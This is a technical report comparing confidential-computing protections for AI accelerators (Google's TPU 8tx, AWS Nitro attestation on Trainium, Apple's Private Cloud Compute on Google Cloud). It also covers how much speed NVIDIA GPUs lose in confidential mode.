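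Customers who want a confidential accelerator from Google have to use an NVIDIA GPU. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* lists two machine types. The A3 High has one H100 and uses Intel's TDX, but it is available only as a spot instance, which Google can take back at short notice. The G4 has one RTX PRO 6000 and uses AMD's SEV. Google made it generally available on 7 August 2026, according to Google Cloud's release notes. Google Cloud (2026) names Intel and NVIDIA as its partners in hosting Apple's private AI service.

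Google announced the TPU 8tx, a confidential TPU system for customers, on 9 November 2026. Five days later, Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still listed it as "Coming soon". Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reported that Google had given no prices or shipping dates.

The TPU 8tx uses the same chip as the TPU 8t, Google's eighth-generation TPU for training. The main change for security is the CPU, which is AMD's fifth-generation EPYC in the 8tx and Axion, Google's own Arm-based CPU, in the 8t. Google hasn't explained the choice. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* plausibly suggests that Google chose EPYC because all of its CVMs run on AMD or Intel CPUs, and a new enclave on Axion would have needed its own qualification before anyone had reason to trust it.

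According to AMD's announcement, the system checks the TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to the CVM's protected memory. Prompts, weights and intermediate results stay encrypted in the CPU's memory and on the way between the CPU and the TPUs, and the hardware isolates them while the TPU computes. This closely resembles TDISP, though AMD doesn't name it. The word "isolates" suggests that data in the TPU's own memory is isolated but not encrypted, as on the H100.

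AMD and Google both call this the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing, which supports what the Google representative said about the earlier ones. Business Standard's *TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* repeats Google's claims that the 8tx has up to two times lower latency than the 8t and almost no performance penalty. The latency figure is probably unrelated to how much the protections slow the system, because the 8tx also has a different network between its chips. By mid-November, Google had not published the attestation design, and no outsider had tested it.

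### Whose failure would expose the data

How useful a TPU is as a second trust chain depends on who controls each part of that chain. The table compares Private AI Compute and the TPU 8tx with the H100 that Google rents out.

| | Private AI Compute | TPU 8tx, as announced | H100 with Intel TDX on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs the accelerator | Google | Google | NVIDIA |
| Makes the CPU enclave | AMD, for the frontend and pipeline | AMD | Intel |
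| Operates the machines | Google | Google or selected customers | Google |
| Sets the reference values | Google, internally | Not published | NVIDIA and Intel |
| Checks the proof | Google's internal service | Not published | The customer, or a service it chooses |
| Can run an outside developer's model | No | Yes, once on sale | Yes |

Google appears in almost every row for Private AI Compute, and Amazon similarly relies on its own hardware for its accelerators. To read the prompts on the H100, Google would have to break Intel's or NVIDIA's protections, for instance with a physical attack like TEE.fail, whereas in Private AI Compute it would only have to change its own approvals. The two chains use very different hardware, but a company that used both would still have all its data in buildings that Google controls.

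The TPU 8tx gives an outside developer a third maker of confidential accelerators, but not a third maker of CPU enclaves. Suppose a developer splits its weights among NVIDIA GPUs with Intel CPUs, AMD's MI455X with AMD CPUs, and TPUs with AMD CPUs, so that a thief needs all three parts. As before, each CPU has a 3% chance of being compromised and each accelerator a 2% chance. The chance of losing all three parts is about 0.012% if all failures are independent, and about 0.15% if one flaw in AMD's CPUs compromises both systems that use them. With only the NVIDIA and AMD accelerators, the chance was 0.24%, so adding TPUs reduces the risk by somewhat more than a third if the AMD CPUs share a flaw, and by a factor of about 20 if all failures are independent.

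Google may not always be the operator. TechRadar reports that selected customers will be able to install the 8tx in their own data centres, and that Oracle plans to offer TPUs in its cloud. Mark Lohmeyer, Google's head of AI infrastructure, argued that the technology lowers the risk of physical operators reaching sensitive data even in other companies' buildings. A developer could then choose another operator, which would separate two entries that Private AI Compute combines.

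The same move gives people physical possession of the hardware and unlimited time to attack it. AMD's fifth-generation EPYC belongs to the Zen 5 family, which TEE.fail attacked. An owner who wanted to extract the weights from an 8tx on his own premises could therefore start from a published technique, without Google's guards there to stop him.

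## Amazon's Trainium and other cloud-custom chips

Amazon designs two families of AI accelerators, Trainium and Inferentia, and rents them out through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), attached to virtual machines called EC2 instances. Google acknowledged that its TPUs lacked confidential computing for customers before the 8tx, whereas Amazon says every instance on its current servers is already confidential. AWS describes the protection as "always on" and says it requires no changes to customers' code.

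Amazon uses "confidential" more loosely in this claim than most of the industry does. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, reserves the term for computation inside a hardware-based, attested enclave. Amazon bases its argument mainly on how it built its servers, and the signed evidence customers can obtain also comes from Amazon.

### What "no operator access" rests on

Since 2017 Amazon has built its servers around the Nitro System. Separate Nitro Cards handle storage and networking, which a hypervisor would normally handle on the main processor. A small hypervisor keeps the virtual machines apart, and a security chip protects the firmware. The hypervisor has no command line and accepts no remote logins. According to AWS, even its most privileged staff can maintain a server only through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. Because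 of these restrictions, Amazon's engineers cannot examine a server where a subtle fault has appeared, and must reproduce the fault with the customer on separate test hardware.

Amazon makes the same promise for accelerators. In an April 2024 post, AWS said that no employee can access the data customers send to a machine-learning accelerator or GPU, and listed Trainium and Inferentia among the instances covered.

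A customer has to take several things on trust, the first being that Amazon built the servers as it describes. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a presentation by an Amazon vice president, acknowledges that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust". Redford and Kuan, consultants at NCC Group, reviewed the architecture for Amazon in late 2022 and early 2023, and NCC Group reported that Amazon has no secondary way into Nitro hosts. The review is useful support, but it covered the design, and Amazon was still describing Trainium2 as "upcoming" a year later.

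The customer also has to trust that the servers stay that way. Amazon can update the Nitro software in the background without interrupting customers, so a customer might not notice a harmful update. Amazon states in its terms of service that its staff have no access to customers' content on Nitro instances. This gives a customer grounds to sue after a breach but can't prevent one. The customer relies on Amazon's guards and access rules for protection against someone who opens the server.

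The best new evidence is Amazon's formal verification of the part of its hypervisor that isolates virtual machines, which Saidi describes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that code does what its specification requires. Wilson puts the proof at 330,000 machine-checked lines and says it rules out unauthorised flows of information between virtual machines. Testing could not establish this. But the proof covers software that Amazon wrote, and customers still have to trust that Amazon installed the proven version on the servers they rent. It also doesn't cover attacks that use a probe on a circuit board.

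### Attesting an instance, step by step

Until 2025, a customer could shut its own administrators out of an instance but couldn't prove to anyone that it had. On 23 September 2025, AWS (2025) released EC2 instance attestation for all customers, "including instances with AI chips and GPUs". Suppose an AI developer wants to run a model on Trainium without giving its own staff a chance to copy the weights. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* and related documentation, the procedure is as follows:

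1. The developer builds an Attestable Amazon Machine Image, a disk image from which instances start. It contains the operating system, the Trainium driver and the serving program, and it leaves out every means of logging in. The build tools also calculate the image's reference measurements.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). A policy on the key allows decryption only for requests that come with matching measurements.
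3. The developer starts an instance from the image. NitroTPM, a virtual version of the Trusted Platform Module, hashes the boot program as the instance starts.
4. Software in the instance supplies the public half of a key pair and asks NitroTPM for an attestation document, which includes that public key. The Nitro hypervisor signs the document.
5. The instance sends the document to KMS with its request. If the measurements match, KMS returns its answer encrypted to the public key.
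6. The instance decrypts the weights and loads them into the Trainium chips.

One short measurement can cover a whole disk because the boot program contains hashes of what it will load later. If someone changes a line of the serving program, the hash of the file system changes, which changes the boot program and its measurement, and KMS refuses the request.

The measurement describes only how the instance started. If an attacker later takes over the serving program through a bug, the measurement stays the same, so the instance can still obtain keys. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* recommends a read-only file system, which discards the attacker's changes at the next restart but doesn't stop an attack under way.

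The developer also has to choose what the key policy checks. If it checks for the exact boot program, the developer must update it with every new image. Checking the certificate that signed the image avoids those updates, but the policy then also accepts old images with known flaws until the developer changes the certificate. Either way, anyone who can edit the policy can remove the check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the model owner's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and grants himself permission to decrypt them.

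### What this proves about the chip

In July 2026, AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* listed as supported both generations of Inferentia instances and the two Trainium2 types, Trn2 and Trn2u. It omitted the original Trainium instances and Trn3, which uses Trainium3, the chip Amazon launched in December 2025. The edition for Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud had the same omissions as of 24 July. A customer could therefore attest a Trainium2 instance but, as far as Amazon had documented, not a Trn3 instance. As of August 2026, AWS's product page *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers* covered speed, memory and energy use but did not mention attestation or a confidential mode.

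Even on Trainium2, the attestation document contains almost nothing about the accelerator. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* lists measurement registers for the instance's firmware, boot program, settings and operating system, but none for the identity or firmware of an AI chip. Two registers cover "pluggable" firmware, which on an ordinary computer includes start-up code supplied by add-on cards, but KMS's conditions for releasing a key don't use them. AWS also fixes the two registers for the earliest boot code at constant values so that it can update that code safely, which means the customer's measurements would stay the same if AWS changed it.

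The list of supported instances includes G5 instances, whose NVIDIA GPUs are older than the H100 and have no confidential mode. It also includes a Grace Blackwell instance, although NVIDIA's own support table omits that platform. Attestation works on these machines because it doesn't depend on the accelerator.

The developer learns which Trainium driver the instance loaded, but the driver sends the weights to whatever device the hypervisor has attached. The document can't show whether that device has the right firmware or whether its debugging features are off.

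This gap matters less for Trainium than it would for a GPU in an unknown data centre. Outsiders can't readily buy a Trainium chip and pass it off as Amazon's, and an attacker could not sign a Nitro document with an Intel key of the kind TEE.fail extracted. AWS also does not support NitroTPM on Outposts, the Amazon servers that customers install in their own buildings. A valid document is therefore some evidence that the machine is in one of Amazon's own regions, which Intel's and AMD's reports do not provide.

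But no other manufacturer vouches for anything in the chain. With NitroTPM, Amazon makes both the device that records the measurements and the hypervisor that signs them. On EC2 instances with SEV-SNP, by contrast, AMD's processor produces the attestation report, as AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* explains, so Amazon couldn't forge one without defeating AMD's protections. A NitroTPM customer can avoid relying on KMS by checking the attestation document on its own server, but Amazon still signs that document.

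Instance attestation is therefore most useful as protection against the cloud customer's own staff. An AI company can use it to show a hospital that none of the company's engineers can log in to the machine that reads patient records. For the same assurance about Amazon's engineers, the hospital still has to rely on Nitro's design, NCC Group's review and the contract.

### Nitro Enclaves

Amazon has offered a stricter kind of isolation, Nitro Enclaves, since 2020. An enclave is a small virtual machine that takes some of the processor cores and memory of an ordinary instance. It has no permanent storage, logins or network connection of its own, and its only link is a local channel to the instance that created it. AWS says that even an administrator of that instance can't access the enclave. The enclave can prove its contents to KMS much as an attested instance does.

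An enclave has no accelerator, which limits its use for AI. In its April 2024 post, AWS wrote that enclaves operated "only in the CPU", which limited the size of the models they could run. An enclave can hold a key, remove names from a document or run a small model, but a model with hundreds of billions of weights would run far too slowly in one.

Instance attestation brings the accelerator inside the protected area by making the whole instance the enclave. This increases the amount of trusted software, because the operating system, accelerator driver and serving program must all be free of serious flaws. Customers are also responsible for removing interactive access. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* tells them to remove every login, block unwanted network traffic and make storage read-only. A customer who forgets one of these steps will still get a valid attestation document,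 but for an image that lets people in.

### Native and bridged accelerators

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper separates accelerators that support confidential computing natively, such as NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, from ordinary ones that need a CPU enclave extended to them. There are two ways to do this extension, which the paper calls bridging. The hardware or hypervisor can let only the enclave use the device, for example by reserving certain processor cores for it, or by giving the device a memory area that the enclave can write to but only the device can read. Alternatively, the whole virtual machine counts as the enclave, including any accelerator attached to it. This is simpler but includes more software that an attacker could exploit.

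Pattern Labs and Anthropic never mention Trainium, but an attested Trn2 instance closely fits the whole-machine version. The Nitro hypervisor reserves the chips for one instance, and the attestation covers the instance's software. The data can then be safe only if several other things are true:

| What must be true | Evidence for an attested Trn2 instance | Evidence for an H100 in confidential mode |
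|---|---|---|
| The CPU side runs the approved software | Document signed by Amazon's hypervisor | Report signed by Intel's or AMD's processor |
| The accelerator is genuine and has approved firmware | Amazon's assurance | Report signed by the GPU |
| The host can't read the accelerator's memory | Amazon's assurance about Nitro | The GPU's firewall, with the mode confirmed in its report |
| Debugging and monitoring features are off | Amazon's assurance | Attestation fails in development mode |
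| A probe between the CPU and the accelerator sees nothing useful | Encryption planned in 2024, not mentioned in the 2025 release | Encrypted link |

The last row is why Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider bridging less than fully secure. In 2024, AWS aimed to encrypt every externally accessible link between devices. It said that Trainium2 would support secure communication between devices, and it planned an encrypted route for customers to load weights into the chip. AWS delivered part of that route with instance attestation, which lets KMS check the software before releasing the key. In the instance attestation announcement, AWS doesn't say whether the links to and between the chips are encrypted.

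The links between chips matter more with each generation. Amazon's UltraServer, a group of connected machines, joins up to 144 Trainium3 chips with a combined 20.7 TB of memory. If the links are unencrypted, an insider with a probe could record the partial results that cross them, but would first have to get past Amazon's guards and other employees.

### Maia, Gaudi and Ascend

Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi and Huawei's Ascend are also AI accelerators. To match a confidential GPU, each would need a documented confidential mode, a report signed by the chip, published reference values for its firmware and a list of the host processors it works with. A buyer should treat a chip as an ordinary accelerator until its maker supplies all four.

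Microsoft rents out confidential virtual machines on Azure and Intel makes TDX, but neither fact shows that the companies' AI chips, Maia and Gaudi, can join an enclave. Prompts sent to a Gaudi card in a TDX server could be readable once they leave the CPU's memory, as with AMD's MI350P.

Microsoft operates its own cloud, so, as with Google's attestation, the question would be whether anyone outside the company could check a report from Maia. Intel sells hardware to other operators and already runs a verification service, so Gaudi would fit more easily into an arrangement where the chip's maker and the machine's operator check each other. Huawei makes CPUs as well as accelerators, so a customer outside China who wanted a second trust chain would find few suppliers common to Ascend and NVIDIA, but might have trouble buying the hardware or finding an independent laboratory to test it.

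### Why the missing enclaves matter for supply

A developer that refused to use any chip without its own enclave would give up a lot of computing power. Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck* (2025) reports that AWS had deployed more than a million Trainium processors by December 2025. Amazon (2025) names Anthropic among its Trainium customers and says that Bedrock, its service for renting access to models, already runs production work on Trainium3. In September 2025, the research company SemiAnalysis described Amazon and Anthropic's Trainium expansion as "multi-gigawatt".

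A developer that serves 60% of its requests on confidential GPUs and 40% on Trainium would need about two-thirds more GPUs to serve the same number of users using only chips with their own enclaves. It could instead send customers with the most sensitive data to the GPUs and everyone else to Trainium. That would protect those customers' prompts but not the model's weights, because every Trainium machine that serves the model needs a copy of them.

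AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes Mantle, a newer engine for Bedrock. The parts of Mantle that handle weights and prompts use NitroTPM attestation, staff can't log in, and software updates must carry a valid signature. Anthropic offers its Claude models through Mantle, but Amazon doesn't say which chips Mantle uses or give users the attestation documents. A user who sends Claude a prompt this way therefore can't tell whether it will reach a GPU with its own enclave or a Trainium chip without one.

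A chip with weaker protection can still help protect the weights if it holds only part of the model. Suppose the GPUs' trust chain has a 5% chance of breaking over some period and Trainium's has a 20% chance, a deliberately pessimistic figure. If each holds a full copy, the weights have a 24% chance of leaking (1 − 0.95 × 0.80), compared with 5% for the GPUs alone. If the layers are split between them, a thief needs both halves, and the chance falls to 1% (0.05 × 0.20). The split does not reduce the chance that some of the users' text leaks, which is still 24%.

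The 1% depends on the two chains failing independently. Different companies designed the current chips, and Nitro's attestation doesn't depend on Intel's or AMD's signing keys. The next generation may be less separate, because NVIDIA says Trainium4 will use NVLink Fusion, its technology for connecting other companies' chips. A flaw in NVIDIA's links could then affect both halves of the model.

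## Apple's Private Cloud Compute on two kinds of hardware

Apple already runs Private Cloud Compute (PCC), its private AI service, on two kinds of hardware. PCC answers Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the model on a person's phone or computer, much as Google's Private AI Compute does for Pixel phones. It launched in 2024 on servers built around Apple's own chips. On 8 June 2026, at its annual developer conference, Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google Cloud, on servers with Intel CPUs, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chips. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes this as an expansion rather than a migration, since Apple's own servers keep running.

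### The service on Apple's chips

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that introduced the service, requires a server to use personal data only to answer the request and to keep none of it afterwards, even in logs. The data must not be visible to anyone but the user, "not even to Apple staff, not even during active processing". Apple calls this stateless computation. It also wants technology, not just company policy, to enforce its guarantees, and it allows no privileged interface that would let maintenance staff bypass them. An attacker should be unable to target a chosen user without attacking the whole system, a property Apple calls non-targetability. Outside researchers must be able to verify all this for themselves.

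Apple meets the last requirement with a public, append-only log of software releases, so it can add entries but can't quietly remove or change old ones. According to *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026), a paper on what PCC can and cannot prove, a device gives a server the key to a request only after checking the server's attestation and finding the measured release in the log. As in Google's service, the request travels through another company's relay with anonymous credentials.

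The device must also verify that it is connected to a real PCC server. EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), an audit of how Apple prepares these servers, describes the procedure. Apple confirms that each machine has arrived unchanged from the factory, and no employee can complete the checks alone. An offline certificate authority issues a certificate only to machines that pass all five checks. After that, the hardware a user has to trust is the server's Apple chip, which runs a stripped-down version of iOS.

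These checks can't ensure that a server deletes a request. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) points out that the request is readable on the server and that only the server's software can ensure deletion. Apple therefore publishes the binaries and provides a Virtual Research Environment, where researchers can run the same software and watch how it handles a request.

Some of PCC's Apple chips were already in co-location sites before the Google arrangement, according to EY's report for the year to 30 April 2026, although Apple's announcement of the arrangement said PCC was moving into third-party data centres for the first time. Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC supplied the physical security at the co-location sites, but EY did not examine their controls. The Google arrangement is new in that another company owns and operates the servers.

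### What Apple had to keep equal

Apple's June 2026 announcement, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, states that the five requirements "remain exactly the same". The device's check carries over most directly. Apple devices will trust only PCC software that Apple has cryptographically approved, wherever it runs, and Apple promises to publish all the binaries for the Google servers too. The evidence behind the check differs, however, because an Apple chip attests to the software on Apple's servers, while on Google's the device has to rely on signatures from other companies' hardware.

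The ban on operator access was harder to reproduce. An ordinary confidential virtual machine (CVM) is meant to be secure whatever software its host runs. Apple doesn't think this is enough, partly because of side-channel attacks, in which someone outside the CVM infers its secrets from things like timing. It therefore requires the host's firmware and operating system to be sound too, and applies the same rules to them as to the software in the CVM: researchers must be able to inspect them, and nobody may have privileged access. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, write that Google and Apple built an open-source host stack for this purpose. To read prompts from the host, an intruder would have to get past the host's restrictions and then defeat Intel's TDX, which is more protection than most confidential deployments offer.

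Apple also divides up the work inside the CVMs. A separate process reads the raw network data of each request, and the software that runs the model restarts after a short time. The attested keys are in another CVM, which takes no input from outside. An attacker who used a malicious prompt to take over the model's serving program should see only the requests passing through it until the next restart, and wouldn't have the key to other users' requests.

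### Where the guarantee differs

Google's staff have physical access to the servers, which only Apple and its landlords had on the original system. TEE.fail, the attack that extracted an Intel CPU's signing key, requires such access. One of Apple's two relevant defences is an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet, so a forger who extracts a key from a server bought elsewhere should have trouble passing that server off as one of Google's. Apple hasn't explained who consults the ledger or when. The ledger would also help little if someone tampered with a server already on it.

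Apple's other defence is to require software attestation to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. InfoQ concludes that an attacker who compromised Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone could not break the verification. This is probably right for outsiders but less so for Google. Apple hasn't said which two roots cover which component, but suppose they are Intel's and Google's Titan, with a 3% chance that someone learns to forge Intel's and a 1% chance for Titan. An outsider, who needs both, has a 0.03% chance. Google already controls Titan, so its chance is 3%, and it has the physical access that an attack on Intel's key requires.

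The rule also covers only proof of what software is running. An attacker who can read a prompt directly from a CVM's memory doesn't need to forge that proof.

Apple's announcement said the Google servers would start with fewer protections, "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections throughout the summer preview period". MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported the same day that the system was not fully implemented. Apple didn't tell preview users which protections were missing.

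Outsiders also have less to examine on the Google side. Apple promised research tools, access to live servers in a research mode, and an updated Security Guide, its main technical document on PCC, later in 2026. The copy of the guide's table of contents on ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' policies, includes no chapter named for Google Cloud. As of 21 October 2026, ConductAtlas had recorded no change to the guide since mid-August. EY's audit ended more than a month before the announcement and covers only how Apple prepares its own machines.

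### One stack is enough to read a request

Apple describes no scheme for splitting a prompt or a model between its own servers and Google's. A device encrypts a request for servers that have passed its check, and a server that receives the request decrypts it and computes on it. At the level of the service, this is replication. Google's servers give Apple more capacity, but an attacker doesn't have to break both systems to read a request. In the earlier example, in which each chain has a 5% chance of breaking, Apple's users are exposed to the 9.75% chance that at least one chain breaks, rather than the 0.25% chance that both do.

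Apple's setup differs from standard replication because its own servers and Google's don't seem to run identical models. Apple assigns Google's servers the most demanding new work, such as complex reasoning and agents that use tools. Wondrasek (2026), a software company's blogger, writes in *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27* that Apple optimised its most capable server model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, for NVIDIA GPUs. If that model can't run on Apple's chips, a thief could steal it from only one kind of server, whereas replication normally exposes a model on at least two. But Apple also couldn't move those requests to its own servers after an attack on Intel or NVIDIA hardware.

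Some requests may pass through both stacks. The Security Guide's contents list an agent that coordinates tools across several PCC servers, and describe servers checking each other's attestations on behalf of the user's device. If an agent on a Google server read someone's messages and then asked an Apple server to make a picture from them, a break in either server would expose part of the conversation, as with a layer split. Apple hasn't said whether such mixed requests occur, but they would leave users more exposed than requests that stay on one stack.

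### What the user can see or choose

Nothing in Apple's announcement suggests that a user or device can choose one stack and refuse the other. The type of task apparently determines which stack handles a request. An attacker who wants to learn what people ask their agents to do would therefore know to target the Google servers.

It may be possible, with effort, to tell which stack served a request. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* notes that users can review the transparency logs on their own devices, and the Security Guide has an appendix on this data, called the Apple Intelligence Report. The two stacks run different low-level software, so their measurements should differ, and a researcher could probably use the published releases to match each measurement to its stack. An ordinary user would need Apple to label the measurements. The report can only describe requests that the device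 has already sent.

In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a thread on Apple's forum, a developer asked how users could tell where a request was processed and whether companies in regulated industries could keep requests within a region. The thread shows no reply from Apple. InfoQ reports that Apple and Google haven't disclosed the Google Cloud regions or the amount of capacity involved.

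Some people would welcome a setting that let them refuse Google's servers, but it could weaken non-targetability. If only a few thousand people chose Apple's chips for a certain kind of request, each would be easier to pick out than among millions.

### Counting the trusted parties

| Role | Apple's servers | Google's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Designs the chips that handle readable data | Apple | Intel and NVIDIA |
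| Anchors the server's start-up | Apple | Google, with its Titan chip |
| Provides the host's software | Apple | Google and Apple together |
| Approves PCC releases | Apple | Apple |
| Keeps track of genuine machines | Apple's certificate authority | Apple's hardware ledger |
| Guards the building | Apple, or one of three co-location companies | Google |

On the original servers, a user trusts Apple with nearly everything, plus a co-location company at some sites, while on Google's servers the user trusts Apple, Google, Intel and NVIDIA. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* describes the change as adding independent hardware roots, but also more vendors, firmware, attestation systems and supply chains that users have to trust. The extra roots help where an attacker must defeat two of them, as with Apple's rule on attestation, but the longer list is a disadvantage where one failure is enough,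 as with a flaw that leaks readable prompts from an NVIDIA GPU.

Both chains of trust depend on Apple's approvals. Someone who stole the means to approve PCC software could get users' devices to accept a malicious release on either kind of hardware, though the release would have to appear in the public log, where researchers might notice it. The hardware itself hardly overlaps, so a flaw in TDX on Google's servers shouldn't affect Apple's chips, or vice versa.

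### What researchers have said and found

Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, doubts that privacy was the reason for the arrangement. Apple built its new models with Google, using the technology behind Gemini, and he thinks it needed Google's computing capacity and then had to find a way to use it without damaging its reputation for privacy. He calls the design an engineering solution to "a business dependency problem". That motive would not affect whether the protections work, but it suggests that Apple didn't add the second vendor to make attacks harder.

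Sandhu also asks what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that it couldn't make of Apple. If the design works, Google shouldn't be able to hand over readable prompts, but a government could order it to help with an attack. If a government ordered Apple to approve altered software, anyone could find a trace of it in the public log. The log wouldn't show a probe that Google had been ordered to attach to a server's memory, because the probe would change no software.

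The most concrete outside finding so far is a flaw in Apple's software, for which Apple paid Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, $150,000. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes it as a path traversal, an error that lets an attacker write files outside the folder meant for them. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, reports that Selmanaj used it during a server's start-up to write files with the system's highest privileges, then diverted data connected with AI requests to his own machine. According to Wondrasek, Selmanaj found the flaw in the Virtual Research Environment, Apple has fixed it, and there is no sign that anyone used it against real users.

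Wondrasek adds that the attestation didn't measure the configuration files the flaw could alter. If so, a tampered server could have shown a device the measurements of an approved release, and the device would have found that release in the log and sent its request. Google's servers start up differently and may well not share this flaw. But their attestation has to cover the settings of a host, a CVM and a GPU from different makers, so there are more settings Apple could fail to measure.

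## What NVIDIA's confidential mode costs in speed

Published estimates of how much output a GPU loses in confidential mode range from about 1% to more than half. Most of this variation comes from the software that serves the model and from how much work the GPU gets at a time. The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed with the protections on.

### Where the time goes

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) timed 96,000 consecutive matrix multiplications on a B300, a faster relative of the B200. The multiplications took 7,029 milliseconds in normal mode and 7,038 in confidential mode. The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory, so its processor can read them directly. A separate test of access to that memory ran about 9% slower in confidential mode.

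The larger delays come from communication. The CPU starts each function on the GPU by sending a command called a kernel launch, which is encrypted in confidential mode. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a launch on a single B200 takes 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. The extra time, about 12 microseconds, is the same however long the function runs, and a model can need hundreds of launches to produce one token. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that most of the extra time is spent setting up the encryption and little on the encryption itself.

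Confidential mode also adds a fixed delay to each data copy. Yin and Wang timed 1,138 small copies from the CPU to newly allocated GPU memory. The average copy took 32 microseconds in normal mode and 1,389 in confidential mode, and these copies accounted for nearly all of the slowdown in that test.

Large copies are slow because only about one CPU core at a time encrypts data for each GPU. On the B300, confidential mode cut the transfer rate from CPU to GPU from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second. This hardly affects a model that is already running, because its weights and KV cache stay on the GPU, but it slows starting a model or bringing back a KV cache that the server has moved to the CPU's memory. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gigabyte model with the standard loader, and cut this to about 8 seconds by copying through several secure channels at once. For transfers between servers,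 *Confidential LLM Inference* cites a limit of 3 gigabytes a second on the confidential H100 instances of the time, compared with 40 on ordinary ones.

When a model runs on several GPUs, confidential mode also slows the traffic between them. On four B200s, encrypted NVLink carried 11% to 18% less data per second, and a small write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Encryption may not explain all of the slowdown, because Verma and Drean measured an extra 9 to 13 microseconds per exchange on Hopper GPUs, which don't encrypt NVLink, and 10 to 15 on Blackwell. They attribute the fixed delay to NVIDIA's closed firmware, which they couldn't examine.

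The B200 study combines these costs in a two-part model. The first part is a fixed delay for every exchange between the CPU and the GPU, so the total delay depends on how many exchanges the software makes. The second part grows with the share of time the GPUs spend sending each other encrypted data.

### A worked example

The first part of the model is easiest to see on a single GPU, where there is no NVLink traffic. The B200 study used vLLM to run Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion weights, on one B200. It served requests in a batch of eight, so the GPU produced one token for each of the eight replies at every step.

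In normal mode, the GPU produced 1,772 tokens a second, so each step took 8 ÷ 1,772 seconds, or 4.51 milliseconds. In confidential mode, it produced 1,179 tokens a second, and each step took 6.79 milliseconds, about 2.27 milliseconds longer. Each launch takes 12.25 microseconds longer in confidential mode, so the difference per step equals the added time of about 185 launches.

A larger batch gives the GPU more arithmetic to do at each step but doesn't change the number of launches, so the 2.27 milliseconds becomes a smaller share of the step. Only the first row of this table is a measurement. The other rows assume longer steps with the same 185 launches.

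| Length of a step in normal mode | Length in confidential mode | Extra time per step | Tokens per second lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 ms (batch of 8) | 6.8 ms | 50% | 33% |
| 9 ms | 11.3 ms | 25% | 20% |
| 15 ms | 17.3 ms | 15% | 13% |
| 30 ms | 32.3 ms | 8% | 7% |

The researchers expect the extra time to fall towards 15% at the batch sizes that commercial services use, which corresponds to the third row.

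The model is less exact than the paper claims. In a stripped-down test program that makes about 181 launches per step, each step took 3.7 milliseconds longer in confidential mode, or about 20 microseconds per launch. The paper calls 12 microseconds a floor and reports about 31 microseconds with eight GPUs working together.

### Four benchmark studies

Some of the people who have measured the penalty also sell confidential computing. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) came from Phala Network, Fudan University and the computing company io.net, which helped fund the study. Phala sells confidential hosting and, in *Confidential LLMs*, advertises an overhead below 5% on the H100 and H200, although its own researchers had measured 6.9% and 8.8% for their smallest model. *Confidential LLM Inference* comes from ETH Zurich, with hardware and other support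 from Intel, whose CPU enclaves it also tests. The B200 study is by two researchers at Confidential.ai, whose name suggests a commercial interest. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) comes from Anonym, which Mozilla owns.

| Study | Hardware | Models | Load | Tokens or requests per second lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | One H100 or H200 | Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights, Phi-3 with 14 billion | One request at a time | 0–7% on the H100, 2–9% on the H200 |
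| *Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025 | One H100 on Azure | Llama 2 with 7 billion weights | Various batch sizes and prompt lengths | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues, July 2026 | One H100 on Google Cloud | Mistral with 7 billion weights, Qwen3 with 30 billion | Up to 100 requests at once | 10–17% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, June 2026 | One to eight B200s | Seven models, the largest with 397 billion weights | 1 to 128 requests at once | About 1–3% well configured, 30–40% with stock settings |

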